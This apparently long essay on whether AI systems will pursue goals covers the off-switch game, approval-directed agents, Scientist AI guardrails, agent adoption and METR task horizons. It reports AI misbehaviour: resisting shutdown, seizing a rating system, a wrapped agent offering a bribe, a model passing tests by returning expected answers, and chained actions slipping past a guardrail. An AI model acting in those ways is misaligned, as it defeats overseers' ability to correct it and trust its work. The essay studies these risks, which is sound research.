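| System unsure of its user's goal | The user's behaviour, as evidence of what she wants | Actions likely to help her, and questions when it is unsure | Staying switched on against her wishes |

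The daily planner, which Shah imagined taking instructions from someone like the baker, still has a reason to pursue subgoals that pay off by the evening. If she tells it to sell 300 loaves by six o'clock, it would need to avoid being shut down at noon. *AI safety without goal directed behavior* lists a possible remedy, an AI that interprets instructions with common sense. It would let the baker cancel the sale because it understands that she wouldn't want it to stop her. Shah thinks an AI could learn this by inferring human norms, which are probably much easier to learn than all of human values.

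Shah's original example of an agent without goals was an AI that imitates people. Dai objected that people pursue goals, so an imitator seems to need the same sort of goal-seeking computation to predict what a person would do in a new situation. If an AI that has watched a ship's captain for years has to enter an unfamiliar harbour, repeating her old rudder movements would wreck the ship. The AI has to work out how she would reach the dock, and an imitator that can't do this is closer to a tool than an agent.

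Shah replied that an imitation of a person need only be as goal-directed as the person, and people are not entirely goal-directed. The imitator would also be unsure what the person would do. If it found an unfamiliar resource, it would take it only if it was confident that she would. Otherwise, it might watch her further or ask. He admitted that the imitation methods of the time didn't work this way, and that a system built with them might take the resource, ignore it or burn it. He also had in mind a system that keeps learning from the person. If developers train an imitator only once, it may keep pursuing her old goal after she changes her mind.

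Another participant pointed out that greater intelligence would make a captain better at achieving her own aims, but would only make her imitator better at predicting her as she is. This makes imitation safer but limits what an imitator can achieve. AlphaGo, for example, began by imitating human games, but surpassed the best players only after also playing against itself. Shah suggested that an imitator might still surpass people if it could reproduce human reasoning much faster or at much greater length.

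The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which may be able to do things their overseer would never have thought of. Christiano calls the overseer Hugh. The agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An ordinary goal-directed agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

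E[*U*(outcome of *a*)],

while an approval-directed agent chooses the one that maximises

E[Hugh's rating of *a*].

An action's later effects count only to the extent that Hugh would consider them. If the agent considered seizing control of the rating system to give itself perfect scores tomorrow, Hugh would rate that action low today.

Dai thought this was much riskier than simple imitation, because the agent searches for the highest estimated rating and so tends to find mistakes in the estimates. Suppose an agent can take 10,000 actions and wrongly gives ten harmful ones a perfect score. An agent that picked at random would choose one of the ten 0.1% of the time, but an agent that searched for the highest rating would choose one every time, provided no other action had a perfect score. Shah replied that people also behave badly and that an imitator can mispredict them. Dai answered that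 people don't search so widely, so they and their imitators are less likely to reach the strange cases where the estimates fail.

A system that is unsure of its user's goal can have a reason to let her switch it off. The standard illustration is the off-switch game. Suppose a robot wants only what its user wants, and is considering an action that would gain her 10 points if it turned out to be what she wanted and cost her 10 if it didn't. The robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*. It can act at once, or it can wait and let her switch it off if she objects. She misjudges the action with probability *e*. The expected values are

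acting at once: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

waiting for her: 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

Waiting is better whenever *p* is less than 1 − *e*. If she is right 95% of the time, the robot should leave the decision to her unless it is more than 95% sure that the action is good. The robot therefore regains an incentive to stay on once it trusts its own judgement more than hers.

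The calculation also assumes that the robot wants what she wants. In the comments on Shah's post, Byrnes asked how anyone could be sure of that, since the robot might have learned a substitute goal that matches hers only in familiar conditions. Shah thought this was a reasonable criticism. Such a robot has to infer preferences from behaviour, and if it infers them wrongly, it will learn a different goal, which could be catastrophic.

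None of these exchanges included a test of an agent without goals of its own against a goal-directed one on hard tasks. Dai also complained that agents without goals of their own confused him, because existing theory is about agents with goals. Shah strongly agreed and considered this the biggest drawback of trying to build them.

### Following instructions without long-term aims

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AI with many strange preferences, and that at least one will be open-ended, so the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies in an essay that strange preferences are most dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term aims as hard as it can. He thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI could be strange in many ways, as long as it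 refuses to do things like resist shutdown.

Carlsmith's proposal relies on the difference between judging actions and judging outcomes. A woman who won't lie considers whether what she is about to say is a lie. She isn't trying to minimise the lies she tells over her lifetime, so she won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies next year. Carlsmith wants AI to treat instructions similarly. An AI that tried to maximise its obedience over time might resist shutdown, since it can't obey anyone when it is off, whereas one that checks only whether its next action follows the instructions would shut down when told to.

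He also doubts that companies have strong commercial reasons to want AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, though they may want AI that plans several years ahead. Even if an AI had one open-ended preference, its aversion to breaking rules and its fear of failure might outweigh that preference, especially if people had left it few opportunities to seize power. AI with short-term aims would also be good enough for many jobs, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour.

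Carlsmith accepts that people will tell some AI systems to pursue long-term outcomes, and that this creates a conflict with the limits placed on how they do so. Suppose a company tells an AI to make as much money as possible but never to lie. The harder the AI looks for profit, the more likely it is to find a way to mislead customers using only true statements. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AI cleverer than people to respect such limits, but he takes some comfort from current models, which behave fairly well in many situations unlike those they were trained on.

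This proposal gives up less ability than the others, because the AI can plan like any other agent once someone tells it to. The AI does worse than other agents only where breaking an instruction would help. For the same reason, the AI is still goal-directed, but its goals depend on instructions that people can withdraw.

### How much goal-directedness people need, and how much is dangerous

Grace accepts that people have reasons to build goal-directed AI, but she questions whether they need the kind that would threaten humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk (existential risk) case* (2022), she argues that only a system that consistently maximises a utility function has a clear reason to control everything it can. Consistent maximisation requires more calculation than any physical system can do. She calls real systems that push towards a goal "pseudo-agents", and they vary enormously.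 A thermostat is a simple one, a better system might also open the windows, and a far more extreme one might build a mining empire to pay for research into keeping the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

A system could be useful without going far along this range. Grace imagines a household robot with a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough good rules, it would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so or try to make itself more consistent. She also doubts that an inconsistent system would always become consistent if it tried. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

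Buyers may also prefer less goal-directed systems, just as employers often favour people who predictably follow the rules over people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If AI becomes harder to control as it gets closer to being a maximiser, its users will suffer some of the side effects and will want to stop short of a full maximiser. But they will probably still choose systems that are more goal-directed than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

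This argument leaves open whether market incentives would keep goal-directedness below dangerous levels, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *d* be a system's goal-directedness, from 0 for a rock to 1 for a perfect maximiser. Suppose the system earns its owner 100*d*, while its side effects cost the owner 80*d*² and everyone else 120*d*². The owner does best at *d* = 0.625, while society as a whole would do best at 0.25. The owner's choice would be below the danger threshold if catastrophe becomes likely only above 0.8, but past it if catastrophe becomes likely above 0.5. Nobody has measured where the danger begins, and Grace warns that a single scale may not capture goal-directedness.

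Grace gives other reasons why the pressure might be weak. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so they may have little use for AI with very distant goals. An AI agent should also be compared with a person using the best available tools. In 2022 an agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than someone using the latest image generator. Grace expects agents to keep an advantage in rapidly changing situations. For a large decision that someone makes once, such as whether to buy a house, consulting a tool takes little extra time. The bookkeeper's approvals took a lot of time because there were so many of them. Grace presents this only as a possibility and doesn't compare actual agents with people using tools on difficult work.

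Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the argument for danger doesn't need perfect maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and they think the important question is how hard that objective is. A system can drive a car across town without being dangerous. But any system that reliably achieves something humanity has failed to do, such as preventing every disease, must use a method nobody has found. They expect most such methods to include steps like gathering resources or manipulating people.

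Competition can also make objectives harder to achieve. If one party uses a very good AI to place its election advertisements, the other party has to win against that AI. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly build AI that leads to disaster, but people might fail to notice a gradual decline, or their safety methods might work up to a certain level of AI ability and then suddenly fail.

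This is a good reply to the household robot example, because the robot's rules would be useless for a task that nobody knows how to do. But a new way of doing a task isn't necessarily dangerous. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the experts but posed no danger, because the program could only place stones on a board. The danger depends on the range of actions available to a system as well as the difficulty of its task, and a system that had to prevent every disease would probably need a very wide range. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that they rely on intuition to judge which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous. The disagreement is therefore partly about which tasks people will give AI systems and how much freedom those tasks require.

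### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without acting on it. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. In a disease outbreak, for example, the world model might propose that the infection spreads through water, food or insects. The inference machine would weigh these theories to estimate how many cases closing a well would prevent. The system is intended to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more intelligent AI safely.

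In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at Bengio's organisation LawZero and elsewhere published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives a more exact account of the part that makes predictions, called the Predictor. They want it to avoid picking up human goals from human writing, so most of its training data record that somebody said something, without treating the statement as true. If a company states on its website that its bridge is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe.

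Suppose that 90% of such bridges are safe, and that companies call a bridge safe 99% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. The probability that this bridge is safe, given the company's statement, is

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92.

The statement has raised the probability by only two percentage points. A system trained to imitate company websites would just write that the bridge is safe. The same method should let the Predictor read a text in which someone pleads for his life and learn that people want to survive, without itself coming to want survival.

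Training must also ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Suppose one version of a model forecasts that a bank will fail, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers choose between versions by checking whose published forecasts came true, they will favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues forbid this selection. Developers can use the bank's failure as data in a later training run, but they can't reward the current Predictor for it.

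A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release an answer or allow an action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm with and without the action. It blocks the action if the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise by more than a set threshold. If the patch would raise the chance of a hospital's computers failing from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. A guardrail with a threshold of about 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, would therefore block the patch.

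Small increases can add up, however. If each of 20 actions raised the log-odds by 0.5, every one would pass, but together they would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that checking each step doesn't guarantee that the whole sequence is safe, and treat its safety as an additional assumption.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

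P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose many Predictors had their internal numbers set at random and were then grouped by similar training scores. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is 100 million, the limit rises to 10%.

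As in the lottery of designs, the result depends on how rare the dangerous systems are and how strongly training favours them. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many wrong safety judgements that all support the same harmful plan. They also argue that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such a plan. Both claims are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* without giving its size, so we still need to measure what this kind of training produces.

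The 2026 paper advances the theory, but much of the practical work remains. It lists requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who said what, but does not provide a finished algorithm for doing so. Its formal claims about accuracy assume unlimited data and computation. According to the paper, researchers still need to check whether the Predictor can judge facts reliably in subjects where its data contain mostly people's opinions. The argument is mathematical, and the paper doesn't compare the Predictor with agents on hard tasks. Such a comparison would be important because the design rules out rewarding the Predictor for bringing about future outcomes, which is how developers would train an agent for long tasks.

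### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can make an agent by adding a short program around it. The program lists possible actions, asks how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and performs the action *a* that maximises

*Q*(goal | do(*a*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's estimate and do(*a*) means that the program takes action *a*. Suppose the goal is to win a building contract. If the predictor estimates a 40% chance with a good bid and an 80% chance with a bribe, the program will offer the bribe. The predictor has no goal and has answered honestly, but the whole system is goal-directed. Shah made the same point in 2019 about systems that reason by formal logic, which are otherwise a standard example of AI without goals.

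Byrnes suggested a question-answering machine that would never consider the effects of its own answers. He argued that it couldn't manipulate its user, because manipulation requires predicting how the user will react. But if the machine could predict the effects of other actions, the same short program would turn it into an agent.

Bengio and colleagues agree that people could use their Predictor inside an agent, and they don't claim that the result would be safe. They want to put any goals in ordinary program code, where people can read and check them, and have the guardrail review each action. This would be an improvement on an agent whose goals are stored in a neural network's numbers, where its developers may not know what they are.

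If the method works, it addresses goals that training produces by accident, but not goals that builders add on purpose. For example, a construction company that wanted more contracts could attach the short program to the Predictor and switch off the guardrail if it kept rejecting profitable actions.

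## What people have built so far

Most of the leading AI companies now build agents on purpose, and many people use them, mainly to write software. People still check much of what the agents do. This is evidence about *r*, the factor by which builders favour goal-directed designs, but it doesn't settle its value, because an agent can work alone for hours without having a goal that outlasts the job.

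### From predicting text to working alone

In 2020 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word. Given the first half of a recipe, it wrote the second half and stopped. It could write an email in the voice of someone with a plan, but it couldn't send the email, and OpenAI hadn't designed it to act.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, answered requests. A program that only continues text may respond to a question with more questions, so OpenAI trained the underlying model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. The resulting assistant was still mostly a tool that replied and then waited for its user, as its developers intended.

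Developers then connected these models to search engines, email and other software. The model writes a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until it writes that the job is finished. Programmers write this loop, which is much like the short program that turns a predictor into an agent. Builders plainly designed agency into these systems, and the same model could be a tool in one product and an agent in another.

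Putting a model in a loop doesn't make it good at long jobs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Reinforcement learning has since helped. It works best where a program can check the answer, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven the gains in programming and mathematics. Models got their persistence, which is part of their agency, from training rather than from hand-written code, but developers chose that training because they wanted what it produced.

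Training also had effects that nobody wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The supplement argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wishing for them, and that AI tends to behave more like an agent as training makes it more effective. But this side effect doesn't show that training turns tools into agents against their builders' wishes, since Anthropic wanted a model that could do an agent's work.

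This makes it hard to split *r* into what builders want and what their methods produce. Developers wanted agents and adopted training that favours agents at about the same time, so we can't tell what the training would have produced if they had wanted only tools. The early language models are the closest we have to a clean test. Prediction training gave them a lot of knowledge, but people had to carry out any actions until programmers wrote a loop that let the models act.

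### What developers say they want

The companies have been open about their aims. The supplement collects several announcements from 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that January that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" within the year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Elon Musk's company xAI introduced its Grok 3 model in similar language. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published that September, the company stated that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Its target is March 2028, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

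Companies that sell agents have reasons to promote them. Their announcements are good evidence of what they are trying to make, but weak evidence of how much work people hand over to agents.

### The agents on sale

The most detailed survey of the market is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They used language models to find 95 candidate products and kept the 30 that met their conditions at the end of 2025. Each product had to be open to the public, suitable for general work and usable without programming skills. It also had to attract a lot of interest or come from a large or prominent developer.

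To count as an agent, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level objective, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. A system met the objective requirement if it could reliably make three tool calls by itself when given a task without step-by-step instructions, which is easier than the example objective, "make money", suggests. A tool call is one use of outside software, such as opening a web page.

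Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by what the user still has to do. At level 1 the user directs everything, at level 4 she only approves, and at level 5 she only watches.

| Type of product | Number | Usual level | How it typically works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | Takes a set of actions, then waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Works through a task on the web with few chances to intervene |
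| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, often 3 to 5 in use | Starts when an email arrives or a database changes |

Agents that do similar jobs can be supervised quite differently. ChatGPT Agent asks its user before it pays for anything, while Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, works without asking for approval after it starts. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products, but found none in four others, even though those agents run autonomously.

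Agents spread quickly in this period. Of the 30 products, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. An earlier edition by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), *The AI Agent Index*, used broader criteria, so comparing the number of entries in the two editions doesn't measure growth. The later edition also doesn't show what share of all AI products are agents, because it covers only agents. Its compilers read public documents and tried some demonstrations, but ran no experiments on how the agents behave.

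None of the conditions depends on whether an agent keeps its objective after the job ends. A business agent that answers complaints for a year could be at level 5 and still treat each complaint as a new job.

### How long people leave agents alone

The amount of autonomy that AI agents offer may differ from the amount people use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, many through its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code works in turns, each of which begins when the user gives an instruction and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

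Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown longer. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January, though they then got somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so better models can't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work.

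Experience also changes how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they still monitor its work.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. At that rate, someone overseeing a job of 1,000 actions could approve the eight irreversible ones and let the agent do the rest without approval. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Gwern Branwen's economic argument predicts this drop, since approving every step takes longest on complicated work.

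However, the agent sometimes stops itself. On very complicated jobs, Claude Code stops to ask what its user meant over twice as often as on very simple ones, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic trains it to ask. A company can therefore sell autonomy and still build in pauses, and customers may well prefer a question to an hour's work in the wrong direction.

All these figures come from one company, Anthropic, whose own model classified the interactions. A person may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Counting tool calls gives more weight to long jobs. If a programming agent makes 200 calls and an agent booking a restaurant makes two, the programming job counts 100 times as much. That may partly explain why software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls and no other field makes up more than a few percent.

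Coding agents have kept spreading since. According to a later Anthropic report, the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that show signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. Evidence about other kinds of work is weaker. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The 62% could also include firms where only one team had tried an agent for a week.

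### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a five-hour horizon may take much less than five hours to do a task of that length.

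METR's method assumes that success becomes steadily less likely as tasks get longer, according to

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β × log(*h*/*t*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how quickly success falls off. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which matters more to someone who wants to leave the agent alone. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

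| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

With natural logarithms, the figures for Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6. Its chance of success is then about 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour one. The agent becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, but it doesn't suddenly stop being useful at any particular length.

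The 12-hour estimate is shaky. It is more than double the figure for Opus 4.5, yet the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks in METR's set.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its estimate with the previous set of tasks was 165 days, and changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the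 differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes a human also isn't a consistent measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Some of the early growth in the series was therefore easier to achieve than it looks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

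METR's tasks have also been neater than most jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of tests. Newsroom America reports that these include longer and more open-ended tasks. For example, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

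### Agents at work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents finished real tasks from the company's researchers without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The average combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Some of the improvement may therefore come from people learning what to ask for.

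Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI figures for the first half of the year, in which more than half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an arrangement in which people decide what needs doing, and several agents take on limited pieces of it and do little high-level planning.

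Yet in October the researchers each ran, on average, the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, Infobae reports. That figure includes failed attempts, so it doesn't mean the agents replaced 5.7 people.

An example with invented times shows why people might rely so heavily on something that fails more than half the time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. She spends 10 minutes explaining it to an agent and 20 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23% she saves an average of

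0.23 × 180 − 30 ≈ 11 minutes.

At October's rate of 46% she saves about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much, although the success rate only doubled. But this depends on her checking the work quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. If checking took her 80 minutes instead of 20, she would lose about seven minutes on each task at October's rate.

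The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data reveal a serious fault in the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

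Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The gap also depends on the success rate chosen, because the OpenAI agents that reach 80% only on 16-minute tasks succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Both descriptions may be right, but Naam's is the better guide to what work people can leave unchecked. Neither gives any reason to doubt that OpenAI's researchers choose to use agents.

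Anthropic's experience is similar. METR spent 11 weeks studying how the company uses AI in its own research. In November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But people remained in control, and much of the benefit came from using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check all of this because the published study was heavily redacted.

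### Shah's expectations from 2019

People want help with their goals, and this has held up best among Shah's reasons for expecting goal-directed AI. People have built systems that accept a task phrased as a goal and work out the steps. Shah's reservation has held up too. An OpenAI researcher who gives agents a few hours of work and then decides what comes next is much like the baker who instructs her AI each morning. The researcher and the agents together pursue a long-term aim, but the agents need only pursue their own tasks.

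The record therefore shows demand for agents, and for agents that can work longer, but not for the kind of machine Wei Dai described, which would keep its goal after its owners changed their minds. The figures on autonomy and task length also can't show whether training has accidentally produced lasting goals, because an agent could finish the same jobs with or without one.

People also built goal-directed systems because such systems can find solutions people would miss. In AI research, the evidence for this is growing but still limited, and agents have so far supplied labour more often than ideas. The researchers in charge of the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, credited people with every central idea. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said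 that his main idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change.

Shah gave little weight to the observation that all known intelligent beings have goals. Language models make it even weaker evidence, because they acquired wide knowledge from predicting text before anyone made them into agents. The argument that a known goal makes a system predictable doesn't seem to be why developers built agents. They advertise the work their agents do, and Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the 30 products.

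Shah's doubt that reinforcement learning would reach long tasks has held up less well. He thought systems trained this way mostly repeated what had worked before, and that training one to run a company would require too many complete attempts. On the version of METR's chart that Naam discusses, the 80% horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Systems that could only repeat old solutions probably couldn't have done that on varied software tasks.

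Shah doubted that systems learning from reward alone would master long tasks, but developers used a different method. Today's models learn from human text first, so they can already program when reinforcement learning begins, and they need far fewer attempts to find something that works. Shah had allowed that some other method might master long tasks, but added that it might not produce goals. Models trained this way have largely mastered tasks of several hours, but we can't tell from the length of a task whether the model doing it has goals.

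His example of a chief executive is still well beyond what agents can do. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or roughly 7.4 doublings beyond the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6. At 131 days per doubling, agents would reach it in autumn 2028, but they would succeed only half the time, and only on tasks like METR's. *METR Time Horizons*, which is based on METR's January figures, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of developers' computing. Reinforcement learning is also harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to appear. It may take years to learn whether a chief executive's merger was a good idea, and training that scored the decision by its outcome would have to wait that long.

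## Whether today's agents pursue goals

The length of a job can't show whether an agent aimed at the result or relied on habits that happened to lead there. Telling the two apart requires situations where a goal and a habit would produce different behaviour, and researchers have tried several ways of creating them.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* quantifies Shah's test of whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better predictions based on a goal are than random guesses.

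Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor and can tell which end has the cheese. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score the mouse, a researcher picks a candidate goal, in this case getting the cheese, and works out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level she assumes the most random behaviour that still gets the cheese that often, so that her prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. She then keeps whichever level best fits the real mouse. If *q* is the probability that this prediction gives to the action the mouse takes, and *n* is the number of actions it could have taken, the score is

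average of [log *q* − log(1/*n*)].

The best prediction here is that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that chose at random would score 0. The score measures how much evidence each choice provides that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese. At 0.19 per choice, about 24 choices would typically favour that explanation over chance by about 100 to 1. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because its choices depend on the cheese just as much.

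The result depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If those outcomes include the system's own actions, anything that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the highest possible score, much as Shah's recipe makes the twitching robot a perfect maximiser. Researchers therefore learn little by scoring a language model on the text it writes, and have to look at the text's effects. If the model's real goal concerns something nobody thought to include, the score will be misleadingly low. Easy goals also give low scores. In a small simulated world, widening the target from one square to as many as four lowered the scores of systems that pursued it perfectly, because more ways of moving around would have done well by chance.

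A more serious limit is that the score covers only situations where someone has observed the system. If the two programs that play noughts and crosses made the same moves, they would get the same score, although only the one that searches could handle reversed rules. The published experiments also cover only small grid worlds, and the calculation may be impractical in complicated settings.

The score also does not separate motive from ability. A mouse that goes the wrong way a fifth of the time may not care much about cheese, or may have a poor sense of smell.

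### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this problem by measuring ability first. The team, which includes Shah, defines goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. The score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

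A score of 0 means that the system did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as its capabilities allowed. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two simulated blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by about 10%. A model comparing an 8-centimetre block with a 7.5-centimetre one would pick the wrong block about a third of the time if it measured each block once, but only about 3% of the time if it measured each 16 times.

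The researchers also had each model measure a single block and do nothing else. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model could average 16.8 but actually averages 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over random divided by its possible gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

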